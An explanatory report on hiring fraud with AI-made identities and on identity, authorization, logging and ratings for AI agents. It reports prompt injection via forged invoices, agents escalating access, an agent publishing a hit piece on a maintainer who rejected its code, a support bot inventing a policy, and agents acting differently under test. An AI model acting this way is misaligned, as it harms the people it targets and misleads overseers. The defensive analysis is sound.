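AI has made it easier to apply for jobs under many names. Recorded Future studied several groups of workers, probably based in China, who used at least 22 invented identities. One group applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, and the operators sometimes sent 60 or more applications in a day. They used AI to write CVs and create profile photographs, and set up a separate chatbot for each identity to keep its life story consistent.

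Clumsy language is also becoming a less useful clue. The July alert still lists unnatural phrasing as a warning sign, but adds that language models can produce convincing profiles and messages.

Refusing to appear on video used to be another clue. Recorded Future notes that British sanctions officials listed it in September 2024, but by January 2025 the FBI was warning that applicants were using AI to change their faces on camera. The company concludes that the workers adapted once employers became suspicious of people who kept their cameras off.

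Much of the AI use that Recorded Future saw in interviews, though, involved workers feeding the interviewer's questions to a chatbot and reading out its answers, sometimes word for word even when they were wrong. Software that looks for synthetic faces would miss this. A better test is to ask applicants to explain a decision in their own past work and then ask why they didn't do it another way. But an honest applicant who is nervous or working in a second language may also pause and sound rehearsed.

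It is much less clear how well interviewers or software can detect synthetic faces and voices in real hiring. The July alert advises employers to look for video that seems manipulated, but gives no figures for how often people spot it or wrongly suspect a genuine applicant. Recorded Future's application counts can't be used to calculate a detection rate either, because they don't show how many synthetic faces interviewers missed. In the study by Yan and colleagues, people were poor at recognising AI teammates in a text chat, which is discouraging but tells us little about video.

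To measure detection properly, researchers would have to put genuine and synthetic applicants through the same live interviews, count how many fakes pass and how many genuine applicants are wrongly flagged as fake, and repeat the test as the technology improves. Until employers have such figures, they should treat a convincing face as weak evidence of identity. Flickering is also only weak evidence of fraud, since bad connections are common.

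### Checking the person who uses the account

Most hiring checks link a document to a name on a particular day, but the danger comes from whoever uses the account over the following months. A firm can check Andrew M.'s papers without error and still not know who later logs in as Andrew M.

The FBI says that no single sign reliably identifies these workers and that aggressive screening carries an unusually high risk of harming honest ones. For example, suppose 1,000 people apply for remote jobs and 10 of them are impostors. A check that flags 90% of impostors and 5% of honest applicants will flag 9 impostors and about 50 honest people, so about 85% of the people flagged will be innocent.

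If the firm acts only when another check with the same error rates agrees, it will act against about 8 impostors and 2 or 3 honest applicants. These rates are invented, and the improvement depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. Travel, for example, may cause an honest employee both to log in from an unfamiliar place and to have a poor video connection. The calculation illustrates the idea behind what the FBI calls "identity in depth", which combines several weak signals throughout a person's employment.

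Meeting a new employee in person exposes a synthetic face and makes it harder to use a doctored photograph, but it doesn't expose a paid stand-in. Two of the men who pleaded guilty in November 2025 had taken drug tests in place of workers overseas, and the July alert reports that helpers sometimes meet employers in person to win their trust. A meeting is therefore most useful if the firm later checks that the same person is attending calls and doing the work. Requiring a meeting also burdens honest applicants who live far from an office, care for a relative or find travel difficult.

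Asking for more documents can create legal problems. The FBI suggests that requiring a US passport or several forms of identification makes fraud harder. But *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a Holland & Knight legal alert by Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026), warns American employers not to demand particular documents, or more than the law requires, when verifying someone's right to work. It recommends applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles and basing suspicion on things like inconsistent records, never on an accent or surname. Lists of banned names are a particularly poor tool because they could block the real Andrew M. if he applied for a job.

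Device and location checks can reveal that a laptop is far from where its user claims to live, or that someone is controlling it remotely. They are less effective against a laptop farm, where the computer stays at the expected address. The FBI says that these workers now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, which also makes it harder to detect a farm by looking for many machines in one place. Welling and colleagues suggest delivering laptops only to someone who shows photo identification, which would stop some helpers but not one who had lent the worker their own name.

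Honest people trigger these checks too. Many use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a computer's location, for privacy or because an employer requires it. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes an investigation by the security company Huntress involving three employees who presented themselves as Chinese. Because using a VPN doesn't prove deception, the investigators also looked at when the accounts were active. Less than half of the activity fell within expected working hours, and it peaked at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time.

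That is also nine in the morning in Tokyo and Seoul, so the hours alone would not have proved much either. Identity papers provided stronger evidence in another of Huntress's cases, where photographs of two employees' identity cards showed the same physical damage because both were of the same card. With constant location tracking, by contrast, an employer learns a good deal about the private lives of people who have done nothing wrong.

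Calling back through a known channel means contacting someone using details the applicant didn't supply. If an applicant gives a former manager's mobile number, the recruiter can ring that company's main office instead. This would catch the worker whose invented identities recommended one another. It is less effective against a stolen identity, because the former employer may truthfully confirm that Andrew M. worked there. Some honest applicants will also have trouble, such as those whose old employer has closed or whose current employer doesn't know they are looking for another job.

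Repeated checks come closest to addressing the real problem because they can catch a substitution after hiring. A manager might hold an occasional unscheduled video call and ask about work the employee finished that week. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), another law firm's guide, says that these workers tend to be reluctant to join spontaneous verification calls. Some genuine employees are reluctant too, such as some parents with a child at home. A paid helper could also stay available for calls, although keeping up with the details of someone else's work is harder than attending one interview.

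The survey of project managers by Kroeger and colleagues suggested that too much checking may also damage trust among coworkers. Checking everyone on a known schedule, with a few random checks, should feel less like an accusation than checking someone on a manager's hunch.

A firm can also limit how much harm an impostor could do. A new developer rarely needs every customer record, and a new accountant doesn't need sole authority to change a supplier's bank details. These limits work whether or not the identity check was right, and they are much less intrusive than monitoring where people live.

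### What carries over to AI agents

The North Korean cases don't show how often anyone misuses an agent's account. They do show that an account can keep the same name when someone else does the work, and agents share this weakness. The finance team might test its invoice agent, Sam Reed (AI), on last year's invoices and rely on the result for months. In that time, the outside company that runs the agent could switch to a cheaper model or pass difficult invoices to human contractors, and the messages would still come from Sam Reed, just as the work still came from Andrew M.

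The change need not involve fraud, since the outside company may consider it a routine update and see no reason to mention it. But the team's evidence would then be about a worker that is no longer doing the job, so the contract should require the company to announce such changes, and the team should repeat its test after each one.

Many of the warning signs used to spot human impostors would be useless for AI agents. The July alert lists signs for platforms to look for, including accounts that stay logged in for unusually long periods, record unnaturally high working hours or connect from several internet addresses in a short time. An agent that handles invoices may do all three on an ordinary day. It also has no face to compare and no home address, and identical copies of it can work for different customers at once. The team would have to judge whether an action, such as a sudden request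 to open payroll files, is unusual for that particular agent.

Other checks are easier to run on software than on people. The team can slip a few invoices with known answers into the agent's work every week without insulting it, invading its privacy or discriminating against anyone. A false alarm may still delay payments to suppliers while someone investigates. Software can also attach a credential to each action, though this proves only which account acted, not necessarily what did the work.

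Calling back to confirm a request works almost the same way when AI agents are on the team. If Sam Reed's account announces new bank details for a supplier, someone should call the supplier on the number the firm already had. The call protects the payment whether the message came from a thief, an agent that made a mistake, or an agent that was misled by a forged invoice.

Agents also make it more important to know who the humans are. Maria Chen, the manager responsible for the agent Sam Reed, may be able to change its instructions and approve its payments. If an impostor held that job under a borrowed name, the firm would not know who had given the orders, even if the agent was genuine and every approval was correctly recorded.

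## How can a team tell which agent acted and on whose authority?

When the invoice agent Sam Reed asks the finance system to prepare a payment, the system has to check that the request came from Sam's account and that someone with the right authority allowed Sam to make it. If the payment turns out to be wrong, the team will need a record of both. Firms can already do this fairly well inside their own systems, as long as the agent has its own account, but it is much harder between firms. Even a perfect record of permissions doesn't show whether the agent did good work or whether somebody tricked it.

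### Signatures, credentials and tokens

A digital signature lets the receiver of a message check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it since. The sender has two linked keys, which are very large numbers. The sender signs with the private key and keeps it secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

A toy version of one common method, RSA, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

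4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The receiver gets the message 4 and the signature 16, and uses the public key to reverse the calculation:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

The result matches the message, so the signature is valid. If a thief had changed the message to 5, the calculation would still give 4, and the receiver would know something was wrong. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, so working out the private key from the public one is impractical. Software also signs a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash, instead of the whole text.

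A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed the message, but the finance system also has to check whose key it is. A party the system already trusts, usually the firm's own identity service, therefore issues a credential, which is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to Sam Reed's account.

The credential identifies Sam but doesn't give Sam permission to do anything. To grant permission, the identity service issues a token, a small signed file that the agent attaches to its requests. Sam's token might contain the following.

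| Part of the token | Example | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Maria Chen | Actions that nobody authorised |
| Agent | Sam Reed | Confusing Sam's actions with Maria's |
| Where it works | The finance system | Use on the payroll system |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, prepare payments up to $5,000 | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | Use by someone who steals it tomorrow |
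| Signature | Made by the firm's identity service | Changes to any of the above |

A central recommendation of *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is to name the person and the agent separately. The white paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. A widely used token format already has an optional "actor" field that identifies who is acting on the person's behalf.

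*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The third, a delegation token, sets out what the agent may do for the user and until when. It refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes, so nobody can attach Maria's permission to a different agent.

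In this design the user signs the delegation token, whereas in the example above the identity service signs it after Maria logs in. Maria's own signature would be better evidence in a dispute, because an administrator of the identity service couldn't have forged it. But every manager would then have to protect a private key, and the firm would need a plan for lost keys.

### One request, from permission to withdrawal

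Suppose in January Maria logs in to the identity service and allows Sam to read supplier invoices and prepare payments of up to $5,000 for three months. The service should refuse to pass on any permission that Maria doesn't have.

Two days later, an invoice for $1,840 arrives. Sam's software uses its private key to prove which account it is and asks for a token. The identity service finds Maria's grant and issues a token valid for 15 minutes. Sam sends the token to the finance system with a request to prepare the payment.

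The finance system checks that the identity service signed the token, that the token is meant for the finance system and has not expired, and that it covers a payment of this kind and size. If Sam also asked to change the supplier's bank details, the system would refuse, whatever reason Sam gave. The finance director then logs in separately, compares the invoice with the purchase order and releases the money.

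This leaves two entries in the log. The first records that Sam Reed, acting for Maria Chen, prepared the payment at 10:04, and includes the number of the grant that allowed it. The second records that the finance director released the money at 11:30. Maria authorised Sam to prepare payments in general but may never have seen this one, so the log shouldn't list her as its approver.

In March, Maria moves to another department and withdraws the permission. The identity service stops issuing tokens to Sam on her authority, but a token issued five minutes earlier could still work for another ten minutes. The finance system could prevent this by checking every request with the identity service, but it would then stop working whenever the identity service did. The delay hardly matters when Sam can only prepare payments, but a firm would want the extra check for an agent that could release them.

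If the firm stops using Sam altogether, it should delete the account and cancel its credentials. South's paper recommends sending the deletion to every connected system, because a forgotten account could give an attacker a way in. Firms have the same problem with employees who leave. A standard called SCIM can create and remove accounts across many systems at once, but an extension that would cover agents is still experimental.

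### An account of its own, or a borrowed login

In the process above, Sam has its own account, but agents often use an employee's login instead. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly give agents their personal or work credentials because that is the easiest way to grant access.

If Sam used Maria's password to prepare a payment at two in the morning, the log would show that Maria did it. She might say she was asleep, but nobody could use the log to check. Sam could also do everything Maria can, such as releasing payments or opening salary records. To stop Sam, Maria would have to change her own password.

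Developers often give agents an API key, a long code that lets one program use another. Like a shared password, a fixed key works for anyone who has it, often gives broad access and doesn't prove who is using it. NIST notes that people also leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a theft. Proof of possession requires the sender to show that it holds a matching private key, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

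An agent with its own account can still act for a particular person. If Maria asks an agent named Sam to find a contract in her files, Sam needs her access. A token that names both of them gives Sam that access while keeping Sam's actions separate from hers in the log.

It is harder to tell whose authority Sam is acting on when Sam works for a whole team. South points out that the main login standards were designed for individual users, and that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by several people with different permissions. Suppose Maria asks Sam in the team's channel about a salary payment. Sam has permission to look up the figure for her, but a junior bookkeeper who isn't allowed to see it can also read the channel. Until better tools exist, a firm could limit Sam in shared channels to information that everyone there is allowed to see, and have it answer other questions privately.

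### When the other party is outside the firm

The finance system accepts Sam's token because it trusts the firm's identity service, but a supplier's computer has no basis for that trust. South's paper concludes that existing standards work well for an agent using several tools inside one organisation but leave serious gaps when agents cross between organisations.

South and Marro's group gives the example of a hospital's agent sending a patient's claim to an insurer's agent. Even if the connection is secure, the insurer has to know that the sending agent represents the hospital. Otherwise, an impostor could submit false claims. The supplier's agent needs the same assurance before it accepts a message from Sam about a disputed bill.

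*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a separate ID to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular plane and leads to its maintenance history, while "Boeing 747" identifies only the type.

Suppose Sam is running three sessions at once, each with a different supplier, and one of them reads a forged invoice. If the log records only "Sam Reed", the team may have to stop all three and check everything they did. If the log also records instance IDs, the team could isolate the session that read the forgery and check its messages first.

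The ID would also contain or link to information about the agent, such as safety tests, past incidents and the company that runs it. To trust this information, the supplier needs to know that the ID arrived unchanged, that it came from the party that claims to have issued it, that it belongs to the instance the supplier is dealing with, and that the issuer is trustworthy. Cryptography can help with the first three but not the last, because a careless company can put a valid signature on a false description of its agent.

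Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with these IDs, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They thought services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on how often those agents can make requests.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Sam might send a Portuguese invoice to a translation agent, which might use a third agent to read the scanned page. Each should receive less authority than the one before. The translation agent needs permission to read that one invoice, but not to prepare payments. The finance system should also be able to trace the chain back to Maria. South found no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions along such chains, and NIST describes one specification, Transaction Tokens, that is intended to provide one.

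### Where standards and products stand in late 2026

A firm can build most of the process for Sam from existing standards, but none of them covers everything. The table draws on *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, and on South's white paper.

| Standard or proposal | What it does | What is missing for agents |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2 | Gives software limited access without sharing a password | Good support for shared agents and for work across firms |
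| SPIFFE | Gives running software a short-lived identity | Permissions, and trust between firms |
| Model Context Protocol | Connects AI models to tools and data | Identity, which it leaves to other standards |
| CIBA | Asks a person for approval on their own device | A way to handle very large numbers of requests |
| AIMS draft | Covers an agent's identity from creation to removal | Answers to important security questions |

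The AIMS draft is one submission to a working group at the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards, so it may change or never be adopted.

With CIBA, the agent sends an approval request to someone's phone and can continue with other work while it waits. South's paper describes this as well suited to agents, while *AI Identity* objects that people can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents would make. Both can be right, depending on how many requests there are. Sam prepares 200 invoices a month, or about ten each working day, and a manager can review that many. If an agent needed ten approvals a minute, the manager would soon be pressing "allow" without reading.

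NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how firms could use products already on the market to apply existing standards to agents. It would cover how to identify agents, limit their permissions, link them to people, log their actions and track the data they use. The project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources for now, so it would help the finance team manage Sam but not deal with an invoice emailed by a stranger's agent.

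The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in the agency's series on agents, followed in October. But in mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments and listed a draft project description as a future step. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where it once used "AI".) The OpenID Foundation's experts warned in their comments to NIST that many people expect more of identity systems than firms have put in place. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes the technology as "still maturing in its use and deployment".

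In 2025, Microsoft and the identity company Okta were offering or developing identity systems for agents without waiting for the standards. South found that the systems worked together only to a limited extent. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, September 2026) describes a platform that controls agents while they run and can also monitor them through hardware. A firm can therefore buy a workable system today, but the system may not recognise agents from another supplier.

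Some of the more detailed proposals are for payments, perhaps because mistakes there are so expensive. Google's payment protocol, for example, attaches the user's signed authorisation to the details of a particular transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) presents a design in which a firm checks an agent's authority against the same record it uses for human staff.

That design also handles a problem that token checks can miss. Suppose Sam is allowed to prepare $20,000 of payments a day and has already prepared $15,000. Two sessions each request $4,000 at once. Each request is checked against the remaining $5,000, so both pass, and the total reaches $23,000. To avoid this, the system in *Provable Authority* reserves the requested amount from the daily limit before it issues a credential, and each credential works only once.

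### When an agent declares nothing

All these methods depend on the agent identifying itself, and some agents don't. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, discusses agents that customers use to fill in forms, buy things or make complaints. Some sign their requests, while others work through the customer's own browser or phone, so the service sees the same account and device as usual.

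Loosemore concludes that a valid login is evidence that someone controls the account, but doesn't prove that a human is at the keyboard. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may sometimes detect an agent, but it can't show whether the customer asked the agent to cancel a contract.

When an agent identifies itself, the briefing recommends checking who runs it, then whether the person's permission covers this exact action, and finally whether the action is within the service's own limits. The customer should get a receipt and a way to challenge the result. The third check matters most when an agent is hidden, because it applies no matter who or what is acting. A service can cap the amount, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual, and make mistakes reversible.

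One of the briefing's diagrams reduces the first check to "No signature, no entry." That rule can work for a separate channel that only agents use. If a service applied it but left its ordinary login page open, operators of undeclared agents could use that page instead, and the rule would apply only to agents that had tried to identify themselves.

Loosemore writes mainly about customers, but the finance team could face the same problem with the accountant who secretly gives the monthly reconciliation to an agent, because the finance system shows only the accountant's normal login. An employer has some advantages over a public service, since it can control what staff install on work laptops and offer an approved agent that is just as convenient. It can also ask for fresh confirmation on a separate device before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. That would stop an agent that controls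 only the laptop, unless the accountant approves the request without reading it.

### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid token from Sam shows the finance system that the request came from Sam's account and that Maria's permission covers it, but not whether Sam read the invoice correctly.

An ordinary credential also doesn't show whether the outside company has switched Sam to a different model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) suggests tying the agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking that signature before every critical action. If the model changed, the check would fail until somebody approved the new version.

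This would be useful, but Sam could behave differently with the same model if someone changed its instructions or gave it a new tool, so the signature would need to cover those as well. And if the outside company uses another firm's model over the internet, it may not have the model's files to check. The finance team would then rely on that firm's word that nothing had changed.

Prompt injection is a more serious problem because instructions hidden in an invoice can mislead Sam even when every identity check works. The resulting request has a genuine signature and looks like any other request in the log.

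Strict permissions can limit the damage. South and colleagues argue that ordinary software should enforce them, using exact rules about which files and tools the agent can use. Telling the agent in plain language to avoid confidential information isn't reliable enough, because the instruction is ambiguous and an attacker may get the agent to ignore it. For example, a hidden message can't directly make Sam's account release payments if the account doesn't have permission to.

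Exact rules are tedious to write, so South and colleagues suggest that an AI model could draft them. Maria might write that Sam can read supplier invoices but not payroll files, and the model would turn this into a list of folders for her to approve. They leave open how reliable the translation would be. Maria could also easily miss one wrong folder in a list of 80.

Even good rules leave some risk. Sam could still send a supplier a false message or prepare a payment that nobody owes. NIST warns that an agent with limited access may find forgotten passwords or exploit weaknesses to gain more access. Firms therefore need to clean up old credentials across their systems, including those unrelated to the agent.

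After an attack, investigators would want to know what Sam had read before it acted. Booth and colleagues proposed a project partly to track where an agent's prompts and data came from. If a log linked the false message to a particular invoice, the team could see that the trouble began with the attachment, which would help them find other sessions that had opened it.

### When an agent speaks for a colleague

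Tracing an action is even harder when an agent stands in for a particular person. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) defines a "twin agent" as one that represents a colleague's knowledge, opinions and way of communicating while that colleague is unavailable. Under this definition, it should never impersonate the colleague or make commitments for them.

Suppose Maria is on leave and her AI twin surprises a bookkeeper by saying that Maria would pay a certain supplier early. The twin may have incomplete information about Maria (a "schema gap"), or it may be right about a view of hers that the bookkeeper didn't know (an "epistemic gap"). The underlying model may also have invented the answer or told the bookkeeper what they seemed to want to hear (a "model artifact"). The message would be the same in all three cases, so the bookkeeper can't tell which has happened.

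A token can prove that Maria's twin wrote the message and that Maria allowed the twin to answer questions, but it can't prove that she holds this opinion. With an invoice, the bookkeeper could at least compare Sam's figure with the original document.

Andersson and Elmqvist go further and argue that colleagues can't learn when a twin is likely to be wrong, because they have no independent access to the person's views. This seems too strong for most teams. The bookkeeper can ask Maria when she returns from leave. If Maria reviewed 20 of her twin's answers each month, her colleagues would gradually learn which subjects it handled badly. But her answer to the bookkeeper may come too late for the payment, and some people will be reluctant to question what seems to be their manager's opinion.

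A twin could help by marking, as the paper suggests, whether it is repeating something Maria wrote or guessing what she would think, and by linking to the document it used. The paper also suggests giving colleagues an easy way to send a doubtful answer to the real person. These ideas come from design discussions about a system still under construction, and nobody has tested them with colleagues. In the meantime, a firm could rule that a twin's statement never counts as approval.

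### Disputes over who wrote something and who answers for it

Authorship can quickly become uncertain. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular open-source tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the project, rejected the code because the project required a human to be involved in contributions. A blog post attacking Shambaugh's motives then appeared under the agent's name.

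Shambaugh described the episode in his own post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Some readers doubted that the agent had acted without a person telling it to. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent's post appeared, nothing public linked the account to a person or showed what instructions the agent had been following. Everyone agreed which account had published the post, so a signature from that account wouldn't have settled the argument about what a human had asked the agent to do.

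In another case, from April 2025, the sender was genuine but had no authority for what it wrote. Users of the programming tool Cursor were logged out when they switched computers, and a support agent with a human first name told them by email that this was company policy. Cursor had no such policy. Michael Truell, one of its founders, apologised and explained that the answer had come from an AI. Authentication would not have protected these customers, because the email did come from Cursor's support service.

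*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian decision, suggests how a tribunal may treat such mistakes. A passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket. Another page on the site gave the correct rule, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

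The passenger didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot or why it made the mistake, since the airline was responsible for its own website. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It concerned false information given to a customer, not whether a firm must honour a contract that an agent made without permission, or who bears the loss if an outside company runs the agent. Loosemore notes that calling the software an "agent" doesn't settle who pays when it goes wrong. The finance team's contract with the company that runs Sam should therefore set out who pays for which errors and require the company to hand over its logs in a dispute.

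### How much should the log record?

Those logs are only useful as evidence if nobody can change them without being detected. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry must also change every later one. A company that holds the whole log could still rewrite all of it, so it should regularly send the latest hash to the customer, who can use it to detect any later change to the entries already logged.

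A detailed log of Sam's work would also contain a lot about people. It might show how long Maria takes to answer messages, which employee keeps asking for help, and what a bookkeeper told Sam about struggling with the workload. Researchers have not settled how much of this an agent's identity should reveal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) lists as an open question when an agent's ID should lead to information about its user, and suggests that in some cases only government authorities should see who the user is.

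The firm's internal log has to include Maria's name, because otherwise nobody could tell whose authority Sam was using. The supplier needs to know that Sam represents the firm and whom to contact, but not what Maria typed to Sam that morning. South and colleagues describe credentials that allow this selective disclosure, where the holder reveals only the facts the other party needs.

The hardest decision is how to log the text of conversations, because investigators may need it to find a prompt injection, but it is also the most private part of the record. A reasonable compromise is to keep two logs. The main log would list every action that affects money, records or outsiders, with the time, the agent and its session, the model version, the person who gave permission and the result. The second would hold conversations and documents, and managers couldn't browse it. Someone outside the team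 would open it only to investigate a particular incident, and the system would record who looked and why.

The firm also has to decide when to delete the conversations. If it deletes them after 30 days, and suppliers usually complain about missing payments after 45, the evidence will be gone when the team needs it. Keeping them for 90 days would cover most of these complaints without storing every remark for years. If a payment is already in dispute, the firm could keep the relevant messages longer and delete the rest on schedule.

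Employees should be able to see the entries made under their own names. Maria is the person most likely to notice that Sam used her permission while she was on holiday, and the log may be her only evidence if someone blames her for a payment she never saw.

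## Can an agent's track record be trusted?

The log of Sam Reed's work for the finance team is also a track record, and the team could use it to decide how much work to give Sam next year. A firm choosing its first agent has no such log and may have to rely on strangers' ratings. A track record can be good evidence about one version of an agent doing one kind of work, as long as the ratings describe real jobs and the raters are who they seem to be. In the open agent registries that researchers have measured, very few ratings came with proof of a real job.

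### How ratings work for freelancers

A reputation system collects reports of how people behaved and shows them to whoever might deal with those people next. According to Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) in *Dissociative Identity*, such a system both gives information and penalises misconduct. A client can use a translator's past ratings to guess how good the next translation will be. A bad rating also means less future work for the translator, so they have a reason to take care even with a client they will never meet again.

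Both effects depend on enough people knowing the ratings. Hu and colleagues cite a result from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's research on how cooperation evolves. Strangers can keep helping one another only if the chance of knowing someone's reputation is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If a favour costs the helper $1 and is worth $5 to the recipient, the chance must exceed 20%.

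In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large marketplace where clients hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and design. Clients gave each worker one to five stars on six qualities, including skills, communication and keeping to schedule. The platform gave better-paid jobs more weight in a worker's score. It also displayed the score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score, presumably so that workers couldn't rely on an old reputation.

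Over six years, the share of workers receiving five stars rose from 33% to 85%. To find out whether the work had improved, the researchers compared the stars with clients' written comments. They estimated that more than half of the rise in scores was inflation, meaning clients gave higher scores without being more satisfied.

For ten months, the platform also asked clients for a private rating that neither the worker nor future clients would see. Of the clients who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% still gave at least four stars in public. When the platform then began publishing the private ratings in batches, those ratings started to rise too, although the written comments hardly changed.

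Some clients said they feared retaliation for low ratings, and others didn't want to harm the worker. Once almost everyone has five stars, a four-star rating does more damage, so clients become even more reluctant to give one.

People may feel less guilty about giving two stars to an AI agent than to a person. Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings inflate more where dealings are personal, which could explain why ratings of products and restaurants are more spread out. But a freelancer who runs an agent can still complain about a bad rating, so it is hard to predict how much agents' ratings would inflate.

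Workers may also try to escape bad ratings by dropping their identity and returning under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, examined what happens when new identities are very easy to get. People can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built up a record. For example, a new freelancer might work for half the usual rate for several months. A cheat who returns under a new name then has to accept that worse treatment again.

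Honest newcomers also have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can produce much more cooperation in their model, where many players meet at random, can change identities and occasionally make mistakes. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the paper, lists two possible solutions, charging for identities and committing each person to a single one.

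### Calculating a score for an agent that changes

The simplest score is the share of jobs that went well. It would rank an agent with one good job out of one above an agent with 98 out of 100. A Bayesian score avoids this by starting from an assumption, called a prior, and updating it after every job. A uniform prior treats all success rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first. It has the same effect as giving every agent one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one:

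score = (good jobs + 1) ÷ (all jobs + 2)

An agent with no history scores 0.5. After 48 good jobs and 2 bad ones, its score is 49/52, or 0.94.

Suppose the operator then replaces the underlying model. The old jobs are still evidence of how the agent will perform, because it has the same instructions and tools and handles the same kinds of invoice, but they are weaker evidence than before. If the team counts each old job as a fifth of a job, the 48 good ones become 9.6 and the 2 bad ones become 0.4. The score falls to 10.6/12, or 0.88.

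The score falls because the team has less evidence about the new version, even though nobody has seen it make a mistake. The uncertainty around the score, measured as a standard deviation, rises from 0.03 to 0.09. Thirteen good jobs in a row would bring the score back to 0.94.

A weight of one fifth is arbitrary. A firm could choose a better weight by giving the old and new versions the same past invoices and comparing their answers. The old record deserves more weight if the answers are nearly identical, and perhaps none if the new version makes different mistakes.

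Changing an agent's instructions can matter more than changing its model. If someone edits Sam's instructions so that invoices without a purchase order count as approved, Sam's record on those invoices becomes almost useless, even though the model is the same. The team should also keep separate scores for domestic bills and credit notes.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system called Cairn, which uses a similar score. AI agents use it to rate websites, software tools and other agents. Cairn halves the weight of old ratings every three days, even if nothing has changed. It also pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5, so a new agent that receives the worst possible rating drops only from 0.5 to 0.458. A three-day half-life may suit a web service that thousands of agents use every hour, but it would discard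 almost everything the finance team learned about Sam last month.

The researchers simulated several kinds of dishonest behaviour. Cairn detected 95% of the agents that worked well at first and then began to fail. It did badly when other agents refused to use any agent with a low score, because suspect agents then got no more work and received no further ratings that could confirm the problem. It also failed abruptly when the share of agents giving false bad ratings approached half.

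### Do agents lack what reputation needs?

Hu and colleagues argue that no formula can fix the underlying problem, because reputation systems assume things that are roughly true of people but false of AI agents. They list eight preconditions for these systems to work.

| Precondition | What it requires | Why agents may not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The same party stays behind the name | The operator can replace the model, instructions or tools and keep the name |
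| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | An update or a new prompt can change how the agent behaves |
| Repeated dealings | The same party comes back | The agent that comes back may be a different one in all but name |
| Memory | Both the party and the community remember | The operator can erase or edit what the agent remembers |
| Observability | Other people can learn how the party behaved | Agents can behave differently when someone is testing them |
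| Sensitivity to penalties | A bad reputation hurts | Software does not experience the loss |
| Costly identity | Starting again is expensive | A fresh copy takes seconds to create |
| Social learning | Others see a punishment and take care | One agent does not learn from what happened to another |

Four features of agents cause these failures. An agent is made of separate parts that someone can swap ("modular assemblage"). Its character depends on text that anyone with access can rewrite ("persona fluidity"). Its memory sits outside the model ("detachable memory"). Hu and colleagues cite one attack that planted false memories with 98.2% success using only ordinary queries. Identical copies can also replace an agent at any time ("trivial fungibility").

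The paper compares an agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personalities would share a single credit score under one name. The comparison is contentious, and the argument doesn't need it. A simpler example is a restaurant that keeps its name and reviews after changing its owner, chef and menu.

Hu and colleagues also think ratings can do harm. People may give an agent riskier work because it has a high score, and an agent can earn that score quickly by completing thousands of trivial jobs before it cheats on a valuable one. When something goes wrong, people may blame the score, even though nobody is responsible for it.

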